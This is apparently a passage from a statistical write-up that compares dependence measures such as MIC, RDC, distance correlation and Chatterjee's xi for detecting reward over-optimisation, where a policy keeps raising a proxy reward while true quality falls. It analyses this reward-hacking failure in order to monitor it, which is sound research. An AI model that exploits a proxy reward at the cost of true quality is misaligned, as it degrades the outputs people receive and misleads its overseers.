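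$$\mathrm{MIC} = \max_{G}\;\frac{I(\text{column},\,\text{row})}{\log\min\{\text{rows},\,\text{columns}\}}.$$

A grid with two rows and three columns gives the noiseless inverted U a score of 1. The horizontal line is at the median quality, and the vertical lines are at p = 0.25 and p = 0.75. Quality is above the median in the middle column and below it in the outer two, so the column determines the row. The mutual information is therefore log 2, and dividing by log 2 gives 1. The same grid would also give a valley a score of 1.

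The main tuning choice is the limit on the number of grid cells. Without a limit, MIC is always 1, because the grid can isolate every point. *Measuring dependence powerfully and equitably* (Reshef, Reshef and colleagues, 2015) cites a recommended limit of $n^\alpha$ cells for $n$ pairs, with α between 0.5 and 0.8. With the common choice α = 0.6, a two-by-two grid needs at least 11 pairs, so nine checkpoint averages would be too few to compute MIC. The two-by-three grid that reveals the hump needs at least 20 pairs.

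Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for computing MIC exactly, so software has used an approximate search. Reshef and colleagues introduced a related statistic, MICₑ, which has the same population value and is much faster to compute.

Like maximal correlation, MIC also reaches 1 too easily. Chatterjee (2019), in *A new coefficient of correlation*, simulated 200 points in two round clusters, one low on both variables and one high on both, with the variables independent within each cluster. MIC was 1.00, and the maximal correlation estimated by ACE was 0.99. A proxy related to true quality in this way could separate good outputs from bad ones but could not rank the good ones, and optimisation needs that ranking once nearly all outputs are good.

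### Random features

The randomised dependence coefficient (RDC) approximates maximal correlation without searching over all functions. Lopez-Paz and colleagues first replace each value with its rank divided by the number of samples. They then generate k random frequencies and phases for each variable and compute sine and cosine waves of the ranks. The coefficient is the highest Pearson correlation between any weighted sum of the proxy's waves and any weighted sum of the quality's waves. Standard software can find this maximum, called the largest canonical correlation, and the procedure takes five lines of code in R.

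RDC's random waves are well suited to the inverted U. If U is the proxy's rank and V the quality's rank, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, then $\cos(\pi V) = \cos(2\pi U)$ on the noiseless curve. Both sides are smooth waves and their correlation is 1, so RDC is close to 1 if its random waves can approximate them.

RDC has two parameters to choose, the number of random frequencies k and their typical size s. Lopez-Paz and colleagues used k = 10, which gives 20 waves per variable. This is too many for a small set of gold labels. With 40 or fewer pairs, some weighted sums of the waves match perfectly whatever the data, so in exact arithmetic RDC is 1. Lopez-Paz and colleagues warn that regularisation becomes necessary when k is at least as large as the sample. RDC also changes with the random draw of frequencies and phases, so a developer tracking it over time should reuse the same draw.

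### Chatterjee's rank correlation

Chatterjee's coefficient ξ (the Greek letter xi) measures how nearly one variable is a function of the other. To compute it, sort the outputs by proxy reward, write down their quality ranks in that order, and add up the sizes of the jumps from each rank to the next. If the total is J and there are no ties,

$$\xi_n(X,Y) = 1 - \frac{3J}{n^2-1}.$$

If quality depends closely on the proxy, outputs with neighbouring proxy rewards have similar quality, so the jumps in quality rank between them are small. If the two are unrelated, the average jump is (n + 1)/3, which makes the expected value of the coefficient exactly zero. *A family of Chatterjee's correlation coefficients and their properties* (Gao and Li, 2024) defines similar coefficients that measure the jumps in other ways.

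As the sample grows, $\xi_n$ approaches

$$\xi(X,Y) = \frac{\int \operatorname{Var}\big(P(Y \ge t \mid X)\big)\,d\mu_Y(t)}{\int \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbf 1\{Y \ge t\}\big)\,d\mu_Y(t)},$$

where $\mu_Y$ is now the distribution of quality. For each quality threshold t, the numerator measures how much the chance of reaching t varies with the proxy. The denominator measures how much there is to explain. The ratio is 0 exactly when the variables are independent and 1 exactly when quality is a function of the proxy. In Chatterjee's two-cluster example, $\xi_n$ was 0.48, a much more sensible description than MIC's 1.00.

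For good-or-bad gold labels, only one threshold matters, and ξ is the square of the correlation ratio, so ξ is 1/3 for all four arrangements in the three-level example. Binary labels contain many ties, so the sample formula needs a different denominator. When proxy rewards tie, Chatterjee breaks the ties at random, which makes the result slightly random.

#### A calculation by hand

Take eight checkpoints from the curve $t = p(1-p)$, with quality measured without noise:

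| Proxy reward | True quality | Quality rank | Jump to next rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0900 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.20 | 0.1600 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.30 | 0.2100 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.40 | 0.2400 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.2475 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.65 | 0.2275 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.1875 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 0.1275 | 2 | – |

The jumps add up to 13, so $\xi_n(X,Y) = 1 - 39/63 = 0.38$. Spearman's correlation for the same data is 0.19.

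For the other direction, sorting the checkpoints by quality gives the proxy ranks 1, 8, 2, 7, 3, 6, 4, 5. Checkpoints of similar quality come from opposite sides of the peak, so the jumps between consecutive ranks are 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 28. This gives $\xi_n(Y,X) = 1 - 84/63 = -0.33$. The value is low because a given quality is consistent with two proxy rewards, even though the proxy reward determines quality.

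Neither number is close to its population value, which is 1 in the first direction and 0.25 in the second if p is uniform between 0 and 1. The second value comes from a formula in *Dependence functions based on Chatterjee's rank correlation* (Limbach, 2026), adapted to this direction. If two outputs are drawn independently from those with the same true quality, ξ is 1 minus three times the average difference between their proxy ranks, with ranks scaled to run from 0 to 1. On the inverted U, the two outputs fall on the same side of the peak half the time, and their ranks are then equal. Otherwise their ranks differ by 0.5 on average. The overall average difference is 0.25, so ξ is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

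#### Small samples

The value of 0.38 is low only because the sample is small. Even when quality rises perfectly with the proxy, each jump is 1 and the coefficient is (n − 2)/(n + 1), its maximum. On a noiseless curve with a single peak, the ranks climb to n and come back down, so the jumps add up to at most 2n − 3. This gives a lowest possible value for such a curve:

| Number of pairs | Quality only rises or only falls | Single peak, lowest possible value |
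|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

With few checkpoints, $\xi_n$ can therefore drop after the peak even if the relation is still noiseless. Noisy gold labels would lower it too, so the drop is not a reliable sign of a turn. $\xi_n$ also varies widely by chance in small samples. For independent variables without ties, its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{2/(5n)}$, or 0.14 for 20 pairs and 0.06 for 100.

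The negative value in the reverse direction comes instead from the regular spacing of the checkpoints, which makes the sorted list alternate between the two sides of the peak every time. Chatterjee's convergence result assumes that the pairs are independent draws, in which case a clearly negative value is unlikely in a large sample. With more checkpoints in the same regular pattern, $\xi_n(Y,X)$ would approach −0.5 instead of 0.25. A negative ξ is evidence that the pairs are not a random sample, and does not indicate whether quality is falling.

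The direction of the calculation can matter greatly in real data too. Chatterjee applied ξ to Francis Galton's 1875 measurements of 700 pairs of mother and daughter pea plants. Pearson's correlation was about 0.35, while ξ was 0.11 for predicting the daughter's pea size from the mother's and 0.92 for the reverse. The reverse value was high because nearly every recorded daughter size occurred with only one mother size, which Chatterjee attributes to a quirk in how the data were collected or recorded. A high ξ can thus reflect the format of the scores, so a developer should check for such patterns before interpreting it.

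### What ξ adds to Spearman's correlation

Since ξ has no sign and Spearman's correlation does, it is natural to compute both. Ansari and Rockel (2026), in *The exact region and an inequality between Chatterjee's and Spearman's rank correlations*, worked out every combination of population values that two continuous variables can have. For a given ξ, Spearman's correlation can take any value between −M and M, where M depends on ξ:

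| ξ | Possible range of Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.43 to 0.43 |
| 0.3 | −0.70 to 0.70 |
| 0.5 | −0.86 to 0.86 |
| 1 | −1 to 1 |

As ξ increases, the range of possible values for Spearman's correlation widens. This range is symmetric around zero, so ξ cannot show whether a relation is rising or falling.

Spearman's correlation can exceed ξ by at most 0.4, when the two are 0.7 and 0.3, so a ξ of 0.3 does not necessarily indicate a weak relation. Ansari and Rockel suggest comparing Spearman's correlation with √ξ, because ξ behaves more like a squared correlation. For Gaussian variables with a Pearson correlation of 0.71, Spearman's correlation is 0.69, ξ is 0.31 and √ξ is 0.56.

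The limit of 0.4 applies to populations, and the gap can be wider in finite samples. Ansari and Rockel cite an example from Zhang (2023), *On relationships between Chatterjee's and Spearman's correlation coefficients*, in which 100 points have a Spearman correlation of 0.75 but a $\xi_n$ of only 0.06. Zhang also proved that when the variables are independent, the two coefficients are approximately independent in large samples. The coefficients therefore provide nearly separate evidence of dependence, and Zhang combines them into one test.

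Ansari and Rockel's second result is more useful for detecting over-optimisation. If a higher proxy reward never lowers the chance of reaching any quality threshold, or never raises it for any threshold, then ξ cannot exceed the absolute value of Spearman's correlation. A larger ξ therefore means that the relation neither consistently rises nor consistently falls in this sense. A hump can cause this, but so can a valley, or a spread of quality that widens as the proxy reward rises while average quality stays the same. A noisy hump may also fail to raise ξ above the absolute value of Spearman's correlation. The result applies to population values, and small samples pull $\xi_n$ down.

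Limbach raises a broader objection to ξ as a summary: very different relations can share one value. One of the examples, a mixture, shows how much this hides. Suppose that quality rank equals proxy rank for a share α of outputs, is exactly reversed for a share β, and is random for the rest. Then ξ = α² − αβ + β², and Spearman's correlation is α − β:

| Outputs with matching ranks, α | Outputs with reversed ranks, β | ξ | Spearman's correlation |
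|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0% | 50% | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |

Selecting for a high proxy reward improves quality in the first row, harms it in the second and leaves its average unchanged in the third. Limbach proposes plotting the full distribution of the rank differences used to compute ξ, which can show whether some outputs follow an exact rule while others are noisy. This distribution is also the same in the first two rows, so the plot does not show whether quality rises or falls with the proxy reward.

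### Cost and comparison

Computing time rarely limits the choice when gold labels are scarce. Chatterjee timed independence tests based on several of these measures. He reshuffled the data 200 times for each test except ξ, whose significance level can be calculated from a formula. With 100 pairs, every test took less than 0.4 seconds. With 10,000, distance correlation took 89 seconds, HSIC 861 and MIC 1,097, while ξ took 0.01. Lin and Han (2021), in *On boosting the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation*, compare each output with many neighbours instead of one, which makes the ξ test more sensitive but slower.

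The table below gives population values for the noiseless curve $t = p(1-p)$, with p uniform between 0 and 1. The Cost column shows how computing time grows with the number of pairs, n, using the straightforward method.

| Measure | Has a sign? | Direction | Value on the inverted U | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's correlation | Yes | Symmetric | 0 | n log n |
| Distance correlation | No | Symmetric | 0.49 | n² |
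| HSIC | No | Symmetric | Positive, depends on the kernel | n² |
| Mutual information | No | Symmetric | Infinite | n² |
| MIC | No | Symmetric | 1 | No known fast exact method |
| RDC | No | Symmetric | Close to 1 | n log n |
| ξ(X,Y) | No | Quality as a function of proxy | 1 | n log n |
| ξ(Y,X) | No | Proxy as a function of quality | 0.25 | n log n |

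## How do generality, power and equitability rank the measures?

Statisticians judge measures of dependence by three criteria. Generality is the ability to detect any form of dependence, given enough data. Power is the chance of detecting a particular relation with a given amount of data. Equitability means giving similar scores to equally noisy relations of different shapes. The measures rank differently on each, and much of the evidence comes from a dispute over the maximal information coefficient (MIC). Power usually matters most for a developer with few gold labels. But even a measure that did perfectly on all three might not show whether true quality is rising or falling.

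### Generality

A measure is general if its population value is zero only when the variables are independent, and its sample value approaches the population value as the sample grows. A test based on such a measure will detect any given dependence with a large enough sample. Distance correlation, HSIC with Gaussian kernels, mutual information, MIC, maximal correlation and Chatterjee's ξ are general, but Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation and the correlation ratio are not.

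A general measure can detect relations whose shapes nobody foresaw. A developer could miss a hump by testing only for a straight line, or miss a relation that falls, rises and falls again by testing only for a hump.

The criterion is pass or fail, so it cannot rank the measures that pass. It also doesn't indicate how much data is enough. Suppose quality depends on the proxy reward only among the top-scoring 1% of outputs. If a developer labels 30 randomly chosen outputs, there is a 74% chance that none comes from that 1%, in which case no measure can detect the dependence.

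### Power

Power is the probability that a test rejects independence when the variables are dependent. It depends on the relation, the number of pairs and the false-alarm rate, usually 5%. To get a cutoff for any measure, one can shuffle the gold labels, as suggested for maximal correlation, and take the value that only 5% of the shuffles exceed.

With 30 pairs of jointly Gaussian variables whose correlation is 0.5, the usual two-sided test of Pearson's correlation has about 81% power. On a symmetric parabola with evenly spread proxy scores and constant noise, the test's power levels off at 12% or less, however many pairs there are. It exceeds the 5% significance level only because the parabola makes the sample correlation more variable than it would be under independence.

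Kinney and Atwal (2014) point out in *Equitability, mutual information, and the maximal information coefficient* that mutual information limits how well any test can detect dependence. If two variables share I bits of mutual information, it typically takes 1/I pairs of observations to double the odds in favour of dependence. For Gaussian variables, that is about 5 pairs per doubling at a correlation of 0.5 and about 15 at 0.3. Going from even odds to 20 to 1 would then take about 21 pairs at 0.5 and 64 at 0.3. These figures assume that the exact form of the relation is already known, so real tests need more pairs.

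### Equitability

Equitability concerns how to interpret a score once a relation has been found. Reshef and colleagues define it for a chosen collection of relations and a chosen measure of their strength. They mostly use noisy functions, $Y = f(X) + \text{noise}$, and measure strength by R², the squared Pearson correlation between f(X) and Y. This R² is 1 for any noiseless function, including a hump. To find out how equitable a statistic is at a given sample size, they proceed as follows:

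1. For each value of R², simulate many samples from every relation in the collection, and find the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the statistic for each relation. The smallest interval that covers all these ranges is the reliable interval.
2. For each possible score, find every R² whose reliable interval contains that score. The smallest interval that covers these values of R² is the interpretable interval.
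3. Take the length of the longest interpretable interval, d. The statistic is then called 1/d-equitable.

If the interpretable interval is short, you can tell from the score roughly how noisy the relation is, whatever its shape. If d is 1, at least one score is compatible with every noise level, from no noise to pure noise.

Distance correlation, for example, has a population value of 0.49 both for the noiseless inverted U, where R² is 1, and for jointly Gaussian variables with a correlation of about 0.54, where R² is 0.29. If the collection contains both relations, the interpretable interval at a score of 0.49 is at least 0.71 long, even with unlimited data.

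Equitability can also be defined as the power to distinguish relations of different strengths. Suppose two values of R², $x_0 < x_1$, are more than d apart. Their reliable intervals cannot overlap, because a score in both would have an interpretable interval longer than d. The top of the lower interval can therefore serve as a cutoff. Scores exceed it at most 5% of the time when R² is $x_0$, and at least 95% of the time when R² is $x_1$. Reshef and colleagues prove that the two definitions are equivalent, provided that the top of the reliable interval rises with R². An ordinary test of independence is the special case $x_0 = 0$. An equitable statistic must also distinguish weak relations from strong ones, which is harder.

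### The dispute over MIC

David Reshef, Yakir Reshef and their co-authors introduced MIC in the journal *Science* in 2011. *MICRAT*, a later paper on gene networks, describes generality and equitability as the two properties that made MIC attractive. The evidence for equitability came from simulations of 21 functions at 24 noise levels, with 250 to 1,000 points per sample. When plotted against noise, MIC scores for different functions fell along roughly the same curve, while estimates of mutual information did not.

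Critics first objected that MIC lacked power. Simon and Tibshirani (2014), in *Comment on "Detecting Novel Associations In Large Data Sets"*, compared it with Pearson's correlation and distance correlation on eight relations with varying amounts of noise. MIC had less power than distance correlation on all of them except a high-frequency sine wave, and less than Pearson's correlation on some, including the straight line. Simon and Tibshirani warned that large searches using MIC would produce too many false positives. Lower power means that real relations make up a smaller share of the findings, even though the cutoff keeps the false-alarm rate the same.

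This comment was already circulating in March 2012, when the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog quoted it in the post *further thoughts on nonparametric correlation measures* (2012). The post also quoted Malka Gorfine, who had run simulations with Ruth and Yair Heller and found that MIC had extremely low power on certain datasets. They were comparing MIC with distance correlation and their own test, HHG.

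*The Generalized Mean Information Coefficient* (2013) proposes improving MIC by adding a parameter that controls how complex a relation the measure favours. In simulations of eight functions at sixty noise levels, the new version had more power than MIC for many relations but generally slightly less than distance correlation. Its gain in power over MIC may have come with a loss of equitability.

*Equitability Analysis of the Maximal Information Coefficient, with Comparisons* (Reshef, Reshef and colleagues, 2013), written by MIC's inventors, concedes the point about power but argues that detecting a relation and measuring its strength are different problems. Distance correlation is better than MIC at detecting many weak relations, but its scores are a poor guide to which relations are strongest.

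### An impossibility proof and its loophole

Kinney and Atwal attacked the claim of equitability itself. They formalised it as a requirement that the measure D be some fixed function g of R²,

$$D(X,Y) = g\big(R^2[f(X),Y]\big) \quad\text{whenever}\quad Y = f(X) + \eta,$$

where the noise η may depend on f(X) but not otherwise on X. They then proved that only a trivial measure, one that gives every relation the same score, can meet this requirement.

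The proof uses the fact that the data do not determine f. Suppose true quality Y equals the proxy reward X exactly, and both are uniform between 0 and 1. If f(X) = X, there is no noise and R² is 1. But f could instead swap the two halves of the range, adding ½ to values below ½ and subtracting ½ from the rest. The noise η = Y − f(X) is then −½ or +½, which the definition permits because η depends only on f(X). R² is now 0.25, although the data have not changed. A measure computed only from the data must have the same value in both cases, so g(1) = g(0.25). Other choices of f and other starting relations extend this to every value of R², so g must be constant.

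The "noise" in this example is completely predictable, which suggests that a narrower definition of equitability might be satisfiable. Reshef and colleagues cite a reply by Ben Murrell, Daniel Murrell and Hugh Murrell titled *R2-equitability is satisfiable* (2014). One way to narrow the definition is to require the noise to average zero at every proxy score. Then f must be the average-quality curve, and R² equals the squared correlation ratio. The correlation ratio is therefore perfectly equitable on these relations, at least in the population.

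Reshef and colleagues reject this kind of solution for exploring data because regression estimates of R² can be zero even when the variables are dependent. This is a problem for a scientist looking for unknown relations of any kind, but it matters little for measuring how average quality varies with the proxy reward.

Kinney and Atwal proposed a different definition, self-equitability. A symmetric measure D is self-equitable if

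$$D(X,Y) = D(f(X),Y)$$

whenever Y depends on X only through f(X). If true quality depends only on how long an answer is, for example, then the answer's full text and its length must have the same score with quality.

This property follows from the data processing inequality, which requires that processing a variable never strengthens its dependence on another. Since f(X) is computed from X, its dependence on Y cannot exceed that of X. Since X affects Y only through f(X), the dependence of X on Y cannot exceed that of f(X) either, so the two are equal. Mutual information and maximal correlation satisfy the inequality, but MIC and distance correlation do not.

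Self-equitability has a drawback for reward monitoring. Kinney and Atwal show that a self-equitable measure stays the same under every one-to-one transformation of either variable. Like maximal correlation, it therefore cannot be used to distinguish true quality that keeps rising with the proxy reward from true quality that rises and then falls.

Kinney and Atwal also repeated the 2011 simulations with 5,000 points per sample. They found that MIC gives systematically higher scores to relations that only rise or only fall than to equally noisy ones that do both. Random scatter had hidden this bias in the smaller samples. Mutual information, by contrast, tracked R² closely once they used one nearest neighbour instead of six in the estimator.

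Reshef and colleagues replied that this comparison covered only one large sample size and one noise model, with noise in Y but not in X. They agreed that mutual information is more equitable than MIC in that setting but denied that this is true in general.

### The 2015 benchmark

To support that answer, Reshef and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They used between 16 and 21 functions, including lines, parabolas, exponentials and sine waves. Four ways of spacing the points and three ways of adding noise (to X, to Y or to both) gave 12 noise models. They tested each noise model with samples of 250, 500 and 5,000 pairs, which made 36 settings. In each setting, they drew 500 samples from every function at each of 41 values of R².

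MICₑ, an improved estimator of MIC, was the most equitable statistic in 32 of the 36 settings. Mutual information was the most equitable in the other four, which all had 5,000 pairs and noise only in Y. Maximal correlation, estimated by the ACE algorithm, was the only other established measure with notable equitability.

The setting closest to reward monitoring has randomly drawn X values and noise only in Y, since a developer knows the proxy reward exactly but measures quality with error. The longest interpretable intervals there were:

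| Measure | 250 pairs | 500 pairs | 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICₑ | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| MIC | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Maximal correlation (ACE) | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Mutual information, better of two settings | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Distance correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| HSIC, RDC and Pearson's correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even the best measure is imprecise with 250 labels. An interval of 0.42 means the same score could come from a relation with an R² of 0.3 or 0.7. A few dozen gold labels would leave even more uncertainty.

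The inventors of MIC and MICₑ ran this benchmark, and some of their choices may have helped their own statistics. For MICₑ and mutual information, they reported the parameter values that gave the best equitability at each sample size. A developer who doesn't know the true R² could not choose parameters this way. The inventors also left out five functions with very steep sections in most of the settings, because every method did badly on them.

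The choice of functions matters more for reward monitoring. Eleven of the 21 functions have a periodic component, and some oscillate many times. Quality is unlikely to oscillate like this as the proxy reward increases. Each result reflects the worst case across all the functions, so a benchmark restricted to functions that only rise, only fall or have a single hump might rank the measures differently.

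### Which measures have the most power?

The same study compared power on the eight relations that Simon and Tibshirani used, with 500 pairs and the best parameter values for each measure. It included three tests that sum evidence over many grids drawn on the scatter plot. HHG sums chi-squared statistics from two-by-two grids. S^DDP, from Heller and colleagues, sums mutual information over finer grids. The total information coefficient, TICₑ, sums the same normalised scores that MICₑ uses, whereas MICₑ takes only the largest.

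One way to summarise power is the smallest R² at which a test has at least a 50% chance of detecting the relation. The table ranks the measures by the average of this value, first over all eight relations and then without the high-frequency sine wave and the circle, which had the most extreme results:

| Measure | Rank, all eight relations | Rank, without sine wave and circle |
|---|---|---|
| TICₑ | 1 | 2 |
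| MICₑ | 2 | 5 |
| S^DDP | 3 | 1 |
| MIC, tuned for power | 4 | 9 |
| HHG | 5 | 6 |
| Maximal correlation (ACE) | 6 | 4 |
| Mutual information | 7 | 10 |
| MIC, original setting | 8 | 11 |
| RDC | 9 | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 10 | 3 |
| HSIC | 11 | 7 |
| Pearson's correlation | 12 | 12 |

Removing two relations moves distance correlation from tenth place to third. The ranking without them is more relevant to reward monitoring, because the remaining relations (a line, a parabola, a cubic, a slow sine wave, a fourth root and a step) look more like plausible quality curves.

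Kinney and Atwal ran a separate power comparison with 320 pairs, on relations that included a straight line and a parabola. On the parabola, Pearson's correlation had almost no power and distance correlation had substantial power. Mutual information, estimated with 20 nearest neighbours, had the highest power on the parabola or close to it, but had much less power than Pearson's correlation and distance correlation on the straight line. MIC had relatively low power on both. Distance correlation is therefore a reasonable compromise for a developer who doesn't know whether the relation is straight or curved.

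The gaps between good tests can be small on real data. Reshef and colleagues cite an analysis of gene expression in which a test related to S^DDP found 3,312 significant relations. HHG detected 97% of these, distance correlation on ranks 86%, and Spearman's correlation 74%, so most of the relations were close enough to a steady rise or fall for a simple rank correlation to find them. Spearman's correlation misses symmetric humps, so these percentages may overstate how well the tests would detect over-optimisation.

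### Power against equitability

Within a single measure, tuning for equitability tends to reduce power. MICₑ, for example, limits the number of cells in its grids. A higher limit allows finer grids, which help to distinguish a strong relation from a slightly weaker one but also offer more ways to fit noise. Because MICₑ takes the highest score over all permitted grids, the extra grids raise its value even when the variables are independent, which makes a weak relation harder to distinguish from chance.

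Reshef and colleagues recommend a maximum grid size of about 4 to 12 cells for testing independence, and about $n^{0.5}$ to $n^{0.75}$ cells for equitability. With 500 pairs, the second range is 22 to 106 cells. The original MIC usually used a maximum of $n^{0.6}$, or about 41 cells, which largely explains the low power its critics found. A single hump needs only six cells, in two rows and three columns, so a developer looking for one has little reason to use finer grids.

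Kinney and Atwal found the same trade-off for mutual information, where using more nearest neighbours raised power but reduced equitability. They explain this in terms of bias and variance. A test has the most power when its statistic varies little by chance, and a systematic error does no harm as long as the cutoff allows for it. But a systematic error that differs between shapes makes their scores incomparable, which reduces equitability.

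Reshef and colleagues suggest using TICₑ to discard insignificant relations and then MICₑ to rank the rest. This makes sense for a search through thousands of relations, but a developer who is testing one proxy against a few dozen gold labels should choose the settings for power.

### ξ and weak relations

Chatterjee published ξ after the 2015 benchmark, so those rankings do not include it. Its main weakness is low power when the relation is weak. For jointly Gaussian variables with a small correlation ρ, ξ is approximately 0.55ρ², so halving the correlation divides ξ by four. Chance variation in $\xi_n$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so detecting the halved correlation with the same power takes 16 times as many pairs, compared with four times as many for Pearson's correlation.

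The table gives the approximate number of pairs needed for an even chance of detecting a Gaussian relation, using one-sided tests with a 5% false-alarm rate:

| Correlation | Pairs needed, Pearson's correlation | Pairs needed, ξ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 31 | 430 |
| 0.1 | 270 | 35,000 |

Hongjian Shi, Mathias Drton and Fang Han proved that this weakness extends beyond one example. When a relation weakens in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the sample size $n$ grows, the power of the ξ test falls to the false-alarm rate, so the test does no better than guessing. Some older rank tests, which also detect all forms of dependence between continuous variables, keep useful power against such relations.

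For a symmetric hump, ξ does better than Pearson's correlation, the reverse of the Gaussian case. The population value of ξ(X,Y) does not change if we rearrange the proxy scores, so a symmetric hump with the same distribution of average quality and the same noise has the same ξ as the Gaussian relation. When R² is 0.25, about 50 pairs would still give ξ a 50% chance of detecting the hump, while Pearson's correlation would be nearly useless however many pairs we had.

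Lin and Han designed their many-neighbour version of ξ to fix this weakness. They proved that it comes close to the efficiency of standard tests for weak Gaussian relations if the number of neighbours grows with the sample size. Zhang's test, which combines ξ with Spearman's correlation, also helps with weak relations that rise or fall steadily, but Spearman's correlation adds almost nothing when the relation is a symmetric hump.

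### Comparing reward models and stages

Equitability was designed for searches with too many relations to examine by hand. Reshef, Reshef and colleagues give the example of 356 health, social, economic and political indicators from the World Health Organization, which form 63,190 pairs. A developer with a single proxy has nothing to rank. Equitability becomes useful when the developer compares several reward models, or the same one at different stages of optimisation, because their relations to quality may have different shapes. Distance correlation, for example, could give a noisy linear relation the same score as a noiseless curved one.

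Any equitable score can also fall between stages of optimisation just because the outputs have become less varied, since R² depends on how much average quality varies across the outputs as well as on the noise. Suppose that this variation and the noise contribute equally to the variance of the gold labels, so that R² is 0.5. If optimisation makes the outputs more alike and halves the standard deviation of average quality, R² falls to 0.2, although the labels are no noisier and the proxy still ranks the outputs correctly.

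A perfectly equitable measure can also miss a change from rising to falling quality. Kinney and Atwal compare two relations of the form $Y = X^2 + \tfrac12 + \eta$, with the same uniform noise η. In the first, X runs from 0 to 1, so the average of Y only rises. In the second, X runs from −1 to 1, so the average falls and then rises. Both have an R² of 0.52 and a mutual information of 0.72 bits, but the squared Pearson correlation is 0.48 in the first and zero in the second. If both plots are rotated by 180°, the first corresponds to a run that stops at peak quality and the second to a run that continues until the whole gain is lost. An equitable measure should give both runs the same score.

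Greater power would not reveal the direction of the dependence either. Suppose a developer takes 30 gold labels at each of three checkpoints, and the correlation between proxy reward and true quality among the outputs is 0.5, then zero, then −0.5. Even Pearson's correlation, used only as a two-sided test, would reject independence 81% of the time at the first and third checkpoints and 5% of the time at the second. A developer who looked only at significance could mistake the harm at the third checkpoint for a recovery.

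## Which statistics show that the relation has turned?

The Pearson correlation between proxy reward and true quality can show when true quality starts to fall, provided we compute it on individual outputs of the current policy. It then changes sign at the peak of true quality, at least under an idealised form of optimisation. A developer with gold labels for outputs of the reference policy can also forecast the peak before optimising. Other statistics help distinguish a real decline in quality from a plateau.

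### The covariance identity

Suppose optimisation multiplies the probability of each output y by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy reward r(y):

$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}}{Z(\lambda)}.$$

Here λ is the strength of optimisation, and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to one. At λ = 0 the policy is the reference policy. As λ rises, the logarithm of each output's probability changes at the rate $r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]$, so outputs with above-average proxy rewards gain probability and the rest lose it. If t(y) is the true quality of output y, then

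$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[t] = \mathbb{E}_\lambda\big[t\,(r - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r])\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(r,t).$$

True quality therefore changes at a rate equal to the covariance of proxy reward and true quality under the current policy. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) also shows this. Pearson's correlation has the same sign as the covariance, so it is positive while further optimisation helps, zero at the peak of true quality and negative once optimisation does harm. This holds even if the relation is not linear.

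Putting r in place of t shows that the mean proxy reward rises at a rate equal to its variance. Dividing one rate by the other gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[t]}{d\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(r,t)}{\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(r)},$$

which is the slope of the best-fitting line through the current policy's outputs. The outputs of a single checkpoint thus show which way the curve of checkpoint averages is heading. No old checkpoints enter the calculation, so it avoids the delay of a moving window.

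*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with five possible outputs, of which the two highest-scoring are rare and poor. Under the reference policy, mean true quality is 0.31 and the correlation between proxy and quality is 0.93. At λ = 3 the correlation has fallen to 0.67, although quality has risen to 0.59. The correlation reaches zero near λ = 6, where quality peaks at 0.67. By λ = 20 the correlation is −0.99 and quality has dropped to 0.40. Maximal correlation is 1 throughout.

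With many prompts, the identity holds for each prompt separately, and average quality changes at a rate equal to the average within-prompt covariance. A covariance pooled across prompts can have the wrong sign, because it also reflects differences between prompts that optimisation cannot exploit. Averaging within-prompt correlations is safer than pooling, but this average can also have the wrong sign near the peak, because it gives too little weight to prompts with widely spread scores.

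The identity describes a small step. For the whole change from the reference policy to the policy at λ, *Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) gives the gain in true quality as $\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(t, w)$, where w is the factor by which an output's probability has changed. This covariance can stay positive well beyond the peak because it compares the current policy with the reference policy rather than with the previous step.

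*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) analyses a common training method in which a model learns to imitate only its outputs that pass some check. It shows that if the check is a proxy, the gain at each decision is proportional to the correlation between the actions' true and proxy advantages under the starting policy. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the policy's average in the same situation. One full round of this training therefore helps when the correlation is positive and does harm when it is negative.

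### Where the identity is exact

$\pi_\lambda$ is the policy that maximises the mean proxy reward minus 1/λ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The identity is therefore exact for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty if training finds $\pi_\lambda$ for every λ.

It also holds for best-of-n if the score is log u, where u is an output's percentile under the reference policy. The selected output's percentile has density $n u^{n-1} = n e^{(n-1)\log u}$, so best-of-n is exponential reweighting with strength n − 1. If n is treated as continuous, mean true quality changes with respect to n at the rate $\mathrm{Cov}_n(\log u, t)$.

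Pearson's correlation depends on the scale of the scores, so replacing the raw proxy reward with log u can move the sign change slightly. In the three-output example from the first section, quality peaks at n = 5, but the ordinary correlation among selected outputs turns negative just after n = 6.

Training a neural network follows the identity only approximately. A gradient method moves the parameters in the direction that raises the mean proxy reward fastest. To first order, true quality then changes at a rate proportional to the inner product of two gradients, that of mean true quality and that of mean proxy reward:

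$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_\theta[t]\cdot\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_\theta[r].$$

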